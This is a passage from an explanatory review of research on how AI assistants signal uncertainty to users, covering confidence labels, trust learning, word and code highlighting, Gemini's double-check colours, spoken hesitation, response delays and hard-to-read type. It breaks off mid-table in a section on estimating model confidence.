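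On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the quality of the suggestion, with high confidence on a right one or low confidence on a wrong one. The advice raised participants' accuracy on these puzzles by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five had medium-confidence labels. Participants whose first answer was wrong usually accepted a right suggestion labeled high confidence, but usually rejected one labeled low confidence.

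So labels can change what people do as well as how they rate an answer. But the 20-point gain isn't what an assistant with accurate labels would achieve. Every participant saw matching and misleading labels in nearly equal numbers, and the researchers separated the puzzles by label type afterwards. Much as in Steyvers and colleagues' analysis of matched hedges, people who followed every label would do well on the puzzles with matching labels and badly on the rest. The experiment also had no group without labels and no group with percentages.

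### Learning what a percentage is worth

Warren and colleagues' participants saw one reply and found out whether it was right. Li and Steyvers gave people 50 rounds of practice, each with a percentage and immediate feedback. With an AI that was neither overconfident nor underconfident, participants correctly judged whether it was right 62% of the time in the first ten rounds and 86% in the last ten. They went from accepting 72% of its right answers to 90%, and from 48% of its wrong ones to 18%.

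Participants with an overconfident AI learned with experience to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, when they accepted 92% of its right ones.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation. If the AI reports confidence $c$, the participant gives it a probability $v$ of being right, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

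Here $b$ is baseline trust, or how much the person believes the AI regardless of the number it gives, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to that number. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes every percentage at face value. When $w$ is 0, the person ignores the percentages, and when it is negative, they trust the AI less as its stated confidence rises.

On average, participants started with $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$. With those values, a person would take "85%" to mean about 86%, but "30%" to mean about 50%, so an answer marked as probably wrong would seem as likely to be right as wrong. People varied widely around these averages, and they were judging coloured dots, so the figures may not carry over to chatbots. If they do, they would help explain why Warren and colleagues found only a modest gap between high and low confidence.

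After each round, both values change in proportion to the person's surprise:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $g$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set how fast the person adjusts. Suppose a participant with the overconfident AI is 90% sure of an answer that turns out to be wrong. The surprise, $g - v$, is −0.9. With that group's learning rate of 0.46 after errors, baseline trust falls by about 0.41, from 0.62 to 0.21. An answer that the AI reports with 50% confidence would now seem 55% likely to be right, down from 65%.

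At the start, the average person in that group would have given an answer reported at 60% about a 70% chance of being right, but by the last round only about 32%.

The equation also helps explain why some participants never learned that their AI was more often right when it reported low confidence. By the end, their $w$ was almost exactly zero, so most of them had stopped using the percentages rather than continuing to trust high ones. Those who did learn this had adjusted their $w$ about 30 times faster after the AI's errors.

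### Learning without being told the answers

Chatbot users often don't find out whether an answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can still work out how reliable an assistant is.

Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. Each then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

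In two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. In a third, with 420 students, it was one the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. The table shows how many participants ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question after a conversation.

| Participant's own answer | Adviser's record | Told the right answers | Not told |
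|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Unsure | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Sure and correct | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right. Those who weren't told the answer relied on the two about equally, and the difference (38% versus 48%) was not statistically significant.

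Even without feedback, participants could partly tell when an adviser was wrong. On the opening questions of the third experiment, advisers persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 48% of the time when arguing for a wrong one. But resisting a bad argument didn't make participants warier of the next one. In the second experiment, participants who got no feedback rated the adviser that was always wrong as making more mistakes than the one that was always right, yet it persuaded them just as often. This is another reason not to infer people's decisions from their ratings.

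These advisers were harder to resist than an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake, because the researchers told the model, GPT-4.5, to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to invent facts. In the third experiment, an adviser that stated its answer without any argument persuaded far fewer people, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% adopted the wrong answer if the adviser had always been right and 6% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

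Trust also started high. A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and participants were told only that they were talking to "an advisor". When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, GPT-5 changed their minds 83% of the time and human advisers did so 50% of the time. Everyone in that experiment got feedback, but a perfect record helped only the AI. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time, compared with 51% and 45% for the human advisers.

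Even accurate feedback can do harm when it shows people only how far to trust the assistant in general. Among people who were sure of a right answer, those who had seen the adviser proved right four times gave up their answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% of the time for those who had the same adviser but no feedback. Unlike Li and Steyvers' AI, the advisers didn't report their confidence in each answer, so participants had a track record to go on but no warning that the fifth answer was different.

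## Colouring and highlighting uncertain text

A percentage or label rates a whole answer, but a long answer can be right on ten points and wrong on one. Highlighting can show readers which parts are uncertain. An assistant might leave "The Suez Canal opened in" plain and shade only "1869", so the reader knows to check the date. But the usual way of choosing which words to shade doesn't directly measure how likely they are to be wrong.

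### How a word gets its shade

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then adds one of them to the text. A highlighting tool shades the tokens in the answer that had low probabilities.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* gives a typical recipe. Many words consist of several tokens, so the researchers averaged the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities and converted the result into an uncertainty score. For a word of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,

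$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose a model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The word scores about 0.26, so it gets a pale shade. But the model had only a 40% chance of writing the whole word (0.5 × 0.8 × 1), and a single token with a probability of 0.4 would score 0.60. Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful just because they have more tokens, but it can also hide doubt about how a word begins.

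A word can be improbable without being false, because the probabilities reflect choices of wording as well as of fact. A model may be certain of the date but split the probability between "The canal opened in 1869" and "The canal was inaugurated in 1869". The tool may then shade "opened" even though it is correct.

A false word can also be very probable, especially after an earlier mistake. One answer in the experiment said that US regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma after approving it for a sinus condition, but the asthma approval came first. The answer then gave two paragraphs of reasons why the sinus condition had come first. Such explanations follow naturally once a model has written the wrong "after", so their words can have high probabilities.

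### Marking code that needs changing

In code, a low probability often doesn't indicate an error, because a model can name a new variable in many equally good ways. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested highlighting the code that a programmer was likely to edit, rather than the code to which the model gave a low probability.

Researchers asked 30 programmers at a technology company to correct three short programs written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Each person worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights on improbable tokens, and one with highlights on tokens likely to need editing. To identify the tokens likely to need editing, the researchers had first asked nine other programmers to correct the same code, with six working on each program. They highlighted every token that at least four of the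 six had edited. They chose the cut-off for improbable tokens so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

One program was supposed to write numbers in base 7, but it added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based highlights marked only that "0". The probability-based ones marked words such as "class", "if" and "return", which were all correct.

| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
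|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the finished code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that people edited | (none) | 26% | 65% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | (none) | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers finished about a minute sooner when highlights marked the tokens they were likely to edit than when highlights marked the tokens the model had rated improbable. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in tests passed were not. Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit over leaving the code unhighlighted.

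As in the puzzle experiment, the number of signals was about the same and their placement made the difference. The well-placed highlights also had a similar advantage, because they marked code that people had already corrected. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a tool on records of what programmers change. For factual answers, the equivalent tool would be trained to predict which claims a fact-checker would correct.

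### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared word shading with two less detailed displays. Its 192 participants, all in the United States and nearly all with degrees, answered eight yes/no medical questions, including several that Kim and colleagues had used. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, wrote the answers, and half of them were wrong. Participants could open links or search Google before deciding. The text of each answer was the same for everyone, and chance decided which display came with it:

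- **No display:** participants saw the answer alone.
- **Whole-answer score:** a figure such as "Uncertainty: 42%" appeared under the answer, with a red bar of matching length.
- **Step diagram:** lines connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty percentage.
- **Word shading:** a darker red marked more uncertain words. Participants could point at a word to see its score, and could hide the shading on words below a level they chose.

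| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole-answer score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Step diagram | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Word shading | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, although one would expect a warning to lower it. Acceptance rose by about 6 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, so people trusted the AI more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this rise is modest, because the two groups' margins of error overlap and the researchers compared the groups on many outcomes. The researchers suggest that word-level cues reassure people, but they didn't test this. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while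 others called it "visual noise".

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The researchers suggest this was because the questions were hard and models' uncertainty scores are often overconfident. The second explanation doesn't fit the whole-answer scores very well. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the four right answers had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who rejected every answer with a score above 40% would have got at least six of the eight questions right (75%), whereas the participants who saw these scores were right 62% of the time.

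Participants had no way to know that 40% was a good cut-off, and eight answers can't show how well such scores work in general. But on these questions, the scores contained useful information that people mostly didn't use. One participant didn't understand how the AI had arrived at its certainty. The wording may also have been a problem. If an answer to a yes/no question has an 87% chance of being wrong, the opposite answer is probably right, but "Uncertainty: 87%" doesn't make that obvious.

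The whole-answer score and the step diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. Some doubt was reasonable, since people with no display rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 and were wrong a third of the time. But the added doubt didn't lead people who saw the displays to better answers.

People with the step diagram also checked less, searching the web for 25% of the questions, compared with 34% for people with no display. They opened fewer links too, although the paper's click figures for this group are inconsistent (32% overall, but 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones). The researchers think people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources.

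People with the diagram searched less, but more selectively. They ran searches on 34% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones, while people with no display searched on both at rates that did not differ significantly. Most of the drop in searching therefore seems to come from right answers, where a search was less likely to help. People with the diagram also accepted no more wrong answers than people without it, so it may have saved them some effort with little downside.

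### Three displays, three estimates

The level of detail may not explain these results, because each display used a different estimate of uncertainty. The word shading came from token probabilities. For the whole-answer score, the researchers asked the model for a number. For the diagram, they had the model score the main claim and each argument, then adjusted those scores with a published method. If word shading made people too trusting, the cause could be the fine detail, the token probabilities or the red shading. The diagram also showed arguments against the answer, which could affect readers regardless of the percentages shown.

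The researchers defend this choice by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method and visual design, and that using one method for all three would be unrealistic. They also reviewed every question to make sure the displays didn't obviously contradict one another.

This is a good defence of the experiment as a comparison of three products that a company might build, but a weaker one of the paper's conclusion that the level of detail shapes how people behave, because the review checked whether the displays roughly agreed, not whether they marked errors equally well. According to the paper, developers can show token probabilities for single words, or combine them for each reasoning step or for the whole answer. An experiment that did all three would keep the estimate the same and change only the level of detail.

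### Highlights that made people more cautious

Bo and colleagues also based their highlights on token probabilities, but their highlights lowered people's reliance on the AI. They marked tokens in strong red if the probability was below about 37%, and in pale pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. Participants first answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance test, on their own. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right about half the time, and answered again. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from their first answer.

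| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |

Highlighting reduced overreliance by 18 points. It also seems to have increased underreliance by 14 points, though that change was not statistically significant. A fixed one-sentence disclaimer asking people to verify the information was the only addition that significantly improved the ratio between the two acceptance rates.

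Like the random hedges in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, the disclaimer probably worked by making people think harder. It did not significantly improve that ratio on the other task, estimating the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see all the time.

On the jar task, highlighting reduced how often people adopted good advice in full, from 47% for plain advice to 30%. Participants also rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and spent longer on it.

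It isn't clear why highlighting made people more cautious here and more trusting in the medical experiment. Bo and colleagues' participants had already chosen an answer, so red marks on the advice gave them a reason to keep their own. The medical participants had no earlier answer to defend, and they could hide some of the shading. Within each experiment, though, highlighting changed acceptance of right and wrong answers in the same direction and by similar amounts, as one would expect if improbable words are a poor guide to which words are false.

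### Red marks on the wrong number

Highlighting worked much better in an experiment where the marks usually fell on the error. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars using a search tool built on GPT-3. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. A second group saw measurements in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw the remaining measurements in green.

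The tool was usually right in the first two tasks. In the third, it tended to understate one car's cargo space, typically by giving the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| Display | Right choice on the third task | Searches on the third task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |

Both colour schemes at least doubled accuracy, mainly because they led people to search again. Of the people who first searched for the full comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question on the third task, compared with 2 of 19 without. On the second task, where the tool was usually right, only 5 of 24 with colours did so. People were therefore using the colours to decide when to check. Unlike Bo and colleagues' participants, they didn't rate the highlighted answers significantly worse.

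The car experiment's design strongly favoured highlighting. The researchers put the correct measurements in the tool's hidden instructions for every search except the first in the third task. Errors were therefore likely to appear in red, and a second search was likely to return the right figure. Participants in the medical study, by contrast, had to find their own evidence on difficult questions. The car experiment shows that people will act on a well-placed highlight when checking is easy, but it doesn't show how often token probabilities would put the highlight in the right place.

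The choice of what to colour probably helped as well. There are fewer ways to write a measurement than to phrase a sentence, so a low probability on a number is more likely to reflect uncertainty about the fact itself. Colouring only names, dates and quantities might avoid many of the false alarms that come from colouring every word.

Even with colours, more than 40% of people chose the wrong car. In an earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, 93% of people with an ordinary search engine were right on a similar task, compared with 47% of those with an uncoloured AI tool. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the coloured answers, because the uncoloured tool used GPT-3.5. The coloured answers came from the older GPT-3 because GPT-3.5 did not provide token probabilities at the time. Developers who build on another company's model can colour words this way only if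 that company makes the probabilities available.

### What unmarked text seems to promise

When a tool marks some of the text as doubtful, readers may assume that it has checked the rest. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and a reader normally checks half at random. She finds about 10 errors. With highlighting, she checks only the marked claims. If the marks cover 12 of the errors, she finds 12 and probably does less work. If they cover only 6, she finds 6 and trusts the other 14 more than she would have without highlighting. Highlighting improves accuracy for her only if the marks cover more errors than she would have found without them.

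The base 7 program shows how this could happen. Deleting the highlighted "0" made the program pass every test, but it still failed in one unusual case that the tests didn't cover. A programmer who fixed only the highlighted character would have left that error in place.

There is less evidence on how often readers make this mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that programmers left 87% of unmarked tokens unchanged when they had edit-based highlights, and 79% of all tokens unchanged when they had no highlights. The second figure should be lower even if the highlights didn't make programmers complacent, because it includes the faulty tokens that edit-based highlights would have marked.

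In the puzzle experiment, people seemed slightly less wary of unhedged errors when the model chose where to hedge, but more wary of them when the hedges marked only known errors. Marking some text as uncertain may therefore make readers trust the rest more or less, and no experiment has established which reaction is more common.

Green highlights make the problem worse because they explicitly mark text as safe. Spatharioti and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure this risk well, since its errors were likely to be highlighted in red. A designer could reduce the risk by using three different marks for "checked", "doubtful" and "not checked", so that plain text doesn't stand for two of them.

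### Google's green and orange highlights

Google offered highlighting to ordinary users through a "Double-check response" button in its Gemini assistant. The button ran a Google search on the statements in an answer and coloured them based on the results. Green meant the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. Plain text meant there wasn't enough information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't meant to be factual. The button also skipped some content, such as code and certain tables.

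Microsoft's design guidance page *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* describes the colours as a visual expression of uncertainty, but they depended on search results, not on the model's internal confidence. This gave them one advantage over token probabilities, because search results can contradict an answer that the model is confident in but has got wrong.

They also had serious weaknesses. A web page that repeated a common mistake could turn a false statement green. Orange marked both statements that other sources contradicted and statements that were merely obscure. Plain text could mean that the tool had been unable to check a statement, but a user might easily think it had found no problem. People also had to press the button, and Warren and colleagues' survey suggests that few users ask a chatbot how reliable its answer is.

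Google appears to have since withdrawn the feature. An older index of its help pages lists an article on viewing sources and double-checking responses, while another version mentions only sources. The article, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, now describes a Sources button that opens a list of links, with no colours. Android Authority's *Gemini could clean up how it shares sources, similar to ChatGPT* (2025) reported that this button began to reach users in April 2025. Google doesn't seem to have explained the change, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the highlights failed.

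OpenAI's playground, a website where developers try out models, has also offered highlighting based on token probabilities. This display suits people studying how a model chooses its words. Someone who only wants to check a date may benefit more from a link to a good source, like those that helped people in the 308-person experiment on explanations.

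## Hesitation: filled pauses, slow answers and hard-to-read text

A voice assistant without a screen can't use highlights, so it has to express doubt in speech, as people do with pauses, "ums" and a rising tone. The rough equivalents in writing are text that arrives slowly or appears in hard-to-read type. A designer could use any of these cues, but people don't always take them as signs of doubt.

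### What hesitation shows in people

Smith and Clark (1993), in *On the Course of Answering Questions*, asked people general-knowledge questions and recorded their spoken replies. Participants then rated their "feeling of knowing" for each question, meaning how strongly they felt they knew the answer even if they couldn't produce it. Finally, they took a test of whether they could recognise the right answers.

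People took longer to answer when their feeling of knowing was weaker, and they more often used a rising tone, a hedge such as "I guess" or a filled pause ("um" or "uh"). But when they said "I don't know", a weaker feeling went with a faster reply. Someone who has never heard of the Suez Canal can say so at once, whereas someone who half remembers the date will search their memory before giving up.

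Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, tested whether listeners can tell from a speaker's delivery how well the speaker knows an answer. They repeated an earlier question-answering study and played the recorded replies to other people, who rated each speaker's knowledge. Slow answers and answers with a rising tone got lower ratings. A slow "I don't know" got a higher rating than a quick one, so listeners also understood that the effect of delay reverses when the speaker gives no answer.

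Natural recordings differ in many ways, so a third experiment used edited recordings in which the pause before the reply lasted either one second or five. The longer pause again lowered ratings of answers and raised ratings of "I don't know". Ratings shifted in the same directions when the pause was filled rather than silent, and Brennan and Williams found no sign that "um" and "uh" meant different things.

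Listeners therefore seem to take hesitation as a sign that the speaker is searching for an answer, and to interpret it further from what the speaker says next. If an assistant said "Um, I don't know", people might conclude that it nearly had the answer and ask again. But these experiments measured impressions of a speaker and didn't require anyone to accept or reject an answer.

### "Ums" in a synthetic voice

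Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where's the uh, hesitation?*, built a synthetic voice from recordings of an Irish man talking without a script. The voice spoke eight sentences, such as "I think that's the more accurate version", with an "uh" at the start, an "uh" in the middle or no "uh". The researchers also set pitch and speed each to low, medium or high, which gave 216 clips. The analysis covered 34 listeners, who rated each clip on a scale from "very hesitant" to "very confident".

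Speed, pitch and the filler "uh" all affected how confident the clips sounded. Clips sounded most confident when they were fast and low-pitched with no "uh", and most hesitant when they were slow and high-pitched with an "uh" in the middle. The "uh" had the strongest effect, especially in the middle of a sentence. Kirkland and colleagues suggest that developers could use fillers for large changes in apparent uncertainty, and pitch and speed for smaller ones.

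This ranking depends partly on how far the researchers varied each cue. The fast clips were only about 19% faster than the slow ones, and a larger difference might have had more effect. Every sentence also began with "I think", so even the most confident clips contained a mild hedge.

A later experiment seems to point the other way. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (Jacka, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 61 people played an online game with a speech agent. Each person and the agent took turns describing and picking out drawings on a grid, and each could see some squares the other couldn't. The ratings cover 56 participants, 30 who heard the agent speak fluently and 26 who heard it begin its descriptions with an "uh" or "um".

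Participants rated the agent's competence and dependability before and after the game. The two groups' ratings were similar beforehand, but afterwards the disfluent agent's were significantly higher, because the fluent agent's ratings had fallen while the disfluent agent's had barely changed. Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited a game where each partner had incomplete information.

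Both results can be true because the experiments measured different things. Kirkland and colleagues asked how sure a single sentence sounded, while Jacka and colleagues asked how capable a partner seemed after 30 turns. A doctor who pauses before naming a rare disease may sound unsure of the diagnosis and still seem more capable because of the pause. The fillers in the game also came at the start of descriptions, where Kirkland and colleagues had found a weaker effect. Participants never learned whether they had picked the right drawing, so they had no reason to connect an "um" with a mistake.

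An "um" used as a warning should make a user doubt one answer, but if it also improves their opinion of the assistant, they may be more willing to accept the next one. Jacka and colleagues caution against using disfluency to influence how competent an agent seems in settings such as healthcare and finance.

### Slow answers

A pause before an answer suggested doubt in the quiz experiments, but it can suggest effort in other settings. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people in all. In the first three, participants imagined forecasting students' success or a product's sales with advice from a colleague or an algorithm. They read that the advice had come, for example, "immediately" or "after a long pause". The table shows how 486 people in the third study rated the accuracy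 of the predictions, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who made the prediction | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| An algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness raised a colleague's rating by about 1.5 points and lowered an algorithm's by 0.2. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. But about four in five thought predicting sales was hard for a person, and about as many thought it was easy for an algorithm, so extra effort improved only the colleague's rating.

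The penalty for slow algorithms was small, but it grew as people saw more predictions. In another study, 236 people rated 12 football predictions from an algorithm that was always quick or always slow. The quick algorithm was rated 0.44 points higher on the first prediction and 0.78 points higher on the last.

Speed also influenced choices that involved money. Two hundred people saw 12 football predictions, each labelled with a response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They chose three and earned a small bonus for each one that came true. Quick predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, although the response times had been assigned at random. Americans favoured quick predictions more than British participants did (67.6% against 59.3%), apparently because they knew less about the English league and so relied more on the response times.

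Those participants read about delays instead of experiencing them, and chatbot users may interpret them differently. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word. The 2-second group rated its replies as slightly less thoughtful (5.8 out of 7) than the other groups did (6.1). Trust did not differ significantly. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it to mean the AI was thinking or processing, while 14% suspected a technical problem.

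The earlier studies offer a possible explanation. When Efendić et al. described a prediction as very difficult, people rated slow predictions as more accurate than quick ones, averaged across predictions from colleagues and algorithms. Tan et al.'s participants may have thought that writing a slogan or advising a friend was hard for a machine. If so, a delay would make an answer seem better, which is the opposite of what a warning should do.

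Votes on a public website also show that delivery affects how people judge an answer. On compar:IA, run by the French government, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, used a cost-saving feature of the site. When a model had already answered the same opening question, a random draw decided whether the site replayed the stored answer, which typically filled the screen in 0.3 seconds, or had the model write a new one, which appeared gradually over a few seconds.

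For 265 stored answers, the researchers had votes on the same text shown gradually and shown all at once. On average, a text won 57% of the votes that picked a winner when it appeared gradually, and 29% when it appeared at once. Compared with the rival answer, voters were also 7 percentage points more likely to call the text incorrect when it appeared at once. Some of the penalty came from contrast with a rival that was still being written, but instant answers drew fewer thumbs-up even when both answers were instant.

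Chen and colleagues studied 324,029 conversations in which answers appeared gradually and heavy demand had slowed some more than others. Slower answers didn't win significantly more votes, and doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question from 23% by about 1.3 percentage points. An assistant that slowed down to show doubt could therefore discourage the follow-up questions that an uncertain answer calls for.

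Ordinary delays don't reliably signal uncertainty. A chatbot may be slow because its servers are busy, the answer is long or the model is working through a hard problem, and the user can't tell which.

Delays are unpopular in speech as well. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked with virtual agents that replied at different speeds, and 22 of them gave slow replies as the reason they liked one agent least. The study also paired the delays with fillers, which can cover a wait. That is a sensible use of "um", but it conflicts with using "um" to mark doubtful answers, because listeners can't tell the two uses apart.

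### Hard-to-read text

Hard-to-read type was popular instead because it was supposed to make readers think harder, however they interpreted it. In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

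Students who read the puzzles in small, pale italics got an average of 2.45 out of three right, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in ordinary type. Alter and colleagues argued that the effort of reading made the problems feel harder, so students stopped trusting their first thought.

The result didn't hold up. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, for a total of more than 7,000 people. Hard-to-read type made no difference to how many puzzles people solved, though it slowed them down slightly. The researchers also found no benefit among people of higher or lower ability, on paper or on screen, or in different settings.

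Even if the effect had been real, it might not have carried over to an assistant's answers. A reader can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle from the text alone, but has to look up a doubtful date.

### An "um" that somebody chose

Human hesitation is informative partly because speakers don't fully control it. Searching memory takes time, and the delay is hard to hide. Wehrle, Grice and Vogeley (2023) write in *Filled Pauses Produced by Autistic Adults Differ in Prosodic Realisation* that people rarely produce filled pauses consciously and deliberately.

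Clark and Fox Tree (2002) instead treat "uh" and "um" as signals that speakers intend for the listener, like other remarks on their own delays and mistakes. In an experiment in *Fillers as Signals* (2014), people used many more fillers when answering a human than when answering a computer. This gives the view some support, because the difference would be odd if fillers were only a by-product of searching memory. Both views may be partly right, with the search causing the delay and the speaker saying "um" to account for it. Either way, a speaker who uses a filler is usually having real difficulty.

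An assistant's "um" has no connection to doubt unless a developer builds one. The assistant may say "um" because the model's internal confidence is low, because someone wanted the voice to sound natural, or because the model learned the habit from recordings of people.

That an "um" is chosen doesn't make it useless, since an assistant's percentages and its "I'm not sure" are chosen too. What matters, as with any signal, is its targeting, which determines how likely an answer that follows an "um" is to be wrong:

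$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{um}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{um} \mid \text{wrong})\,\Pr(\text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{um})}$$

Suppose an assistant is wrong 20% of the time, and says "um" before 60% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. An answer that follows an "um" then has a 50% chance of being wrong (0.12 ÷ 0.24), so the "um" is a useful warning. If the assistant also says "um" before a random 20% of all its answers to cover a slow connection, the chance drops to about 35%. If it says "um" only to sound natural, equally often before right and wrong answers, the chance is 20%, the same as for any other answer.

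The "um" sounds the same in all three cases, and listeners used to human speech may take it as a sign of real doubt. Users can at least recognise a percentage as a calculated figure and ask where it came from.

Listeners may also interpret vocal cues differently once they suspect a speaker is faking. *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* reports that people agreed on which ways of speaking sounded certain. When judging whether a speaker might be faking confidence, they still relied on the sound of the voice, but they disagreed about whether the same sound suggested honesty or pretence. Users who learn that an assistant's hesitation is scripted might similarly disagree about whether to treat it as a warning or an act. The experiment used human speakers, so this is a guess about assistants.

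None of these experiments tied synthetic hesitation to a real model's confidence and then measured which answers people accepted. A good test would compare "ums" on the model's least confident answers with the same number of "ums" placed at random, and count how many right and wrong answers people accepted. An "um" based on a confidence estimate as weak as GPT-4.1's in the puzzle experiment would probably help no more than the written hedges did.

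It is still reasonable to consider hesitation in speech, but without evidence that an "um" works better, a phrase such as "I'm not sure about the date" is the safer choice. Reading out a percentage for every claim would be tedious, while an "um" takes a fraction of a second and can mark the exact word in doubt, as in "The Suez Canal opened in, um, 1869". The spoken phrase takes only a second or two longer, identifies the doubtful part just as well, and can't be mistaken for a slow connection.

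### Listeners who may miss the cue

Hesitation also works less well for some users. Screen readers, which read text aloud to blind people, don't normally convey that the type is hard to read, and they would read a typed "um" like any other word. For people with low vision, pale type can make the answer itself unreadable. The World Wide Web Consortium's accessibility guidelines set a minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, which pale grey on white doesn't meet.

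There is little evidence on how non-native listeners interpret a synthetic "um". Jacka and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, so their result may not apply to other listeners. Fillers differ between languages, and the bilingual experiment on written hedges showed that the same people can respond differently to a hedge in Japanese and in English.

*Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* found no significant difference in how the two groups interpreted uncertainty in synthetic speech. The researchers caution that participants in the test could concentrate on the voice and reason about it deliberately, which takes a lot of effort and is harder in everyday conversation. Someone who is also following a recipe or directions may not have that attention to spare.

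## Training a model to hedge in line with its confidence

In the experiments with people, hedging helped or harmed depending on which answers were hedged. Developers therefore need a way to estimate the model's internal confidence in each answer and to make the wording match that estimate.

### Estimating internal confidence

Estimating confidence from token probabilities takes the least extra computation, because the model produces them anyway. But, as with highlighting, companies often hide these probabilities, and they mix doubt about facts with doubt about phrasing. Sampling avoids both problems but takes more computation. A developer asks the model the same question several times and checks how often the answers agree in meaning. The developer can also ask the model whether its answer is true, or ask for a percentage.

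*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compares these estimates on SimpleQA, a set of short but difficult factual questions. It also converts the models' own hedges into numbers. The table gives the AUC of each estimate, counting refusals to answer as zero confidence.

| Estimate | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
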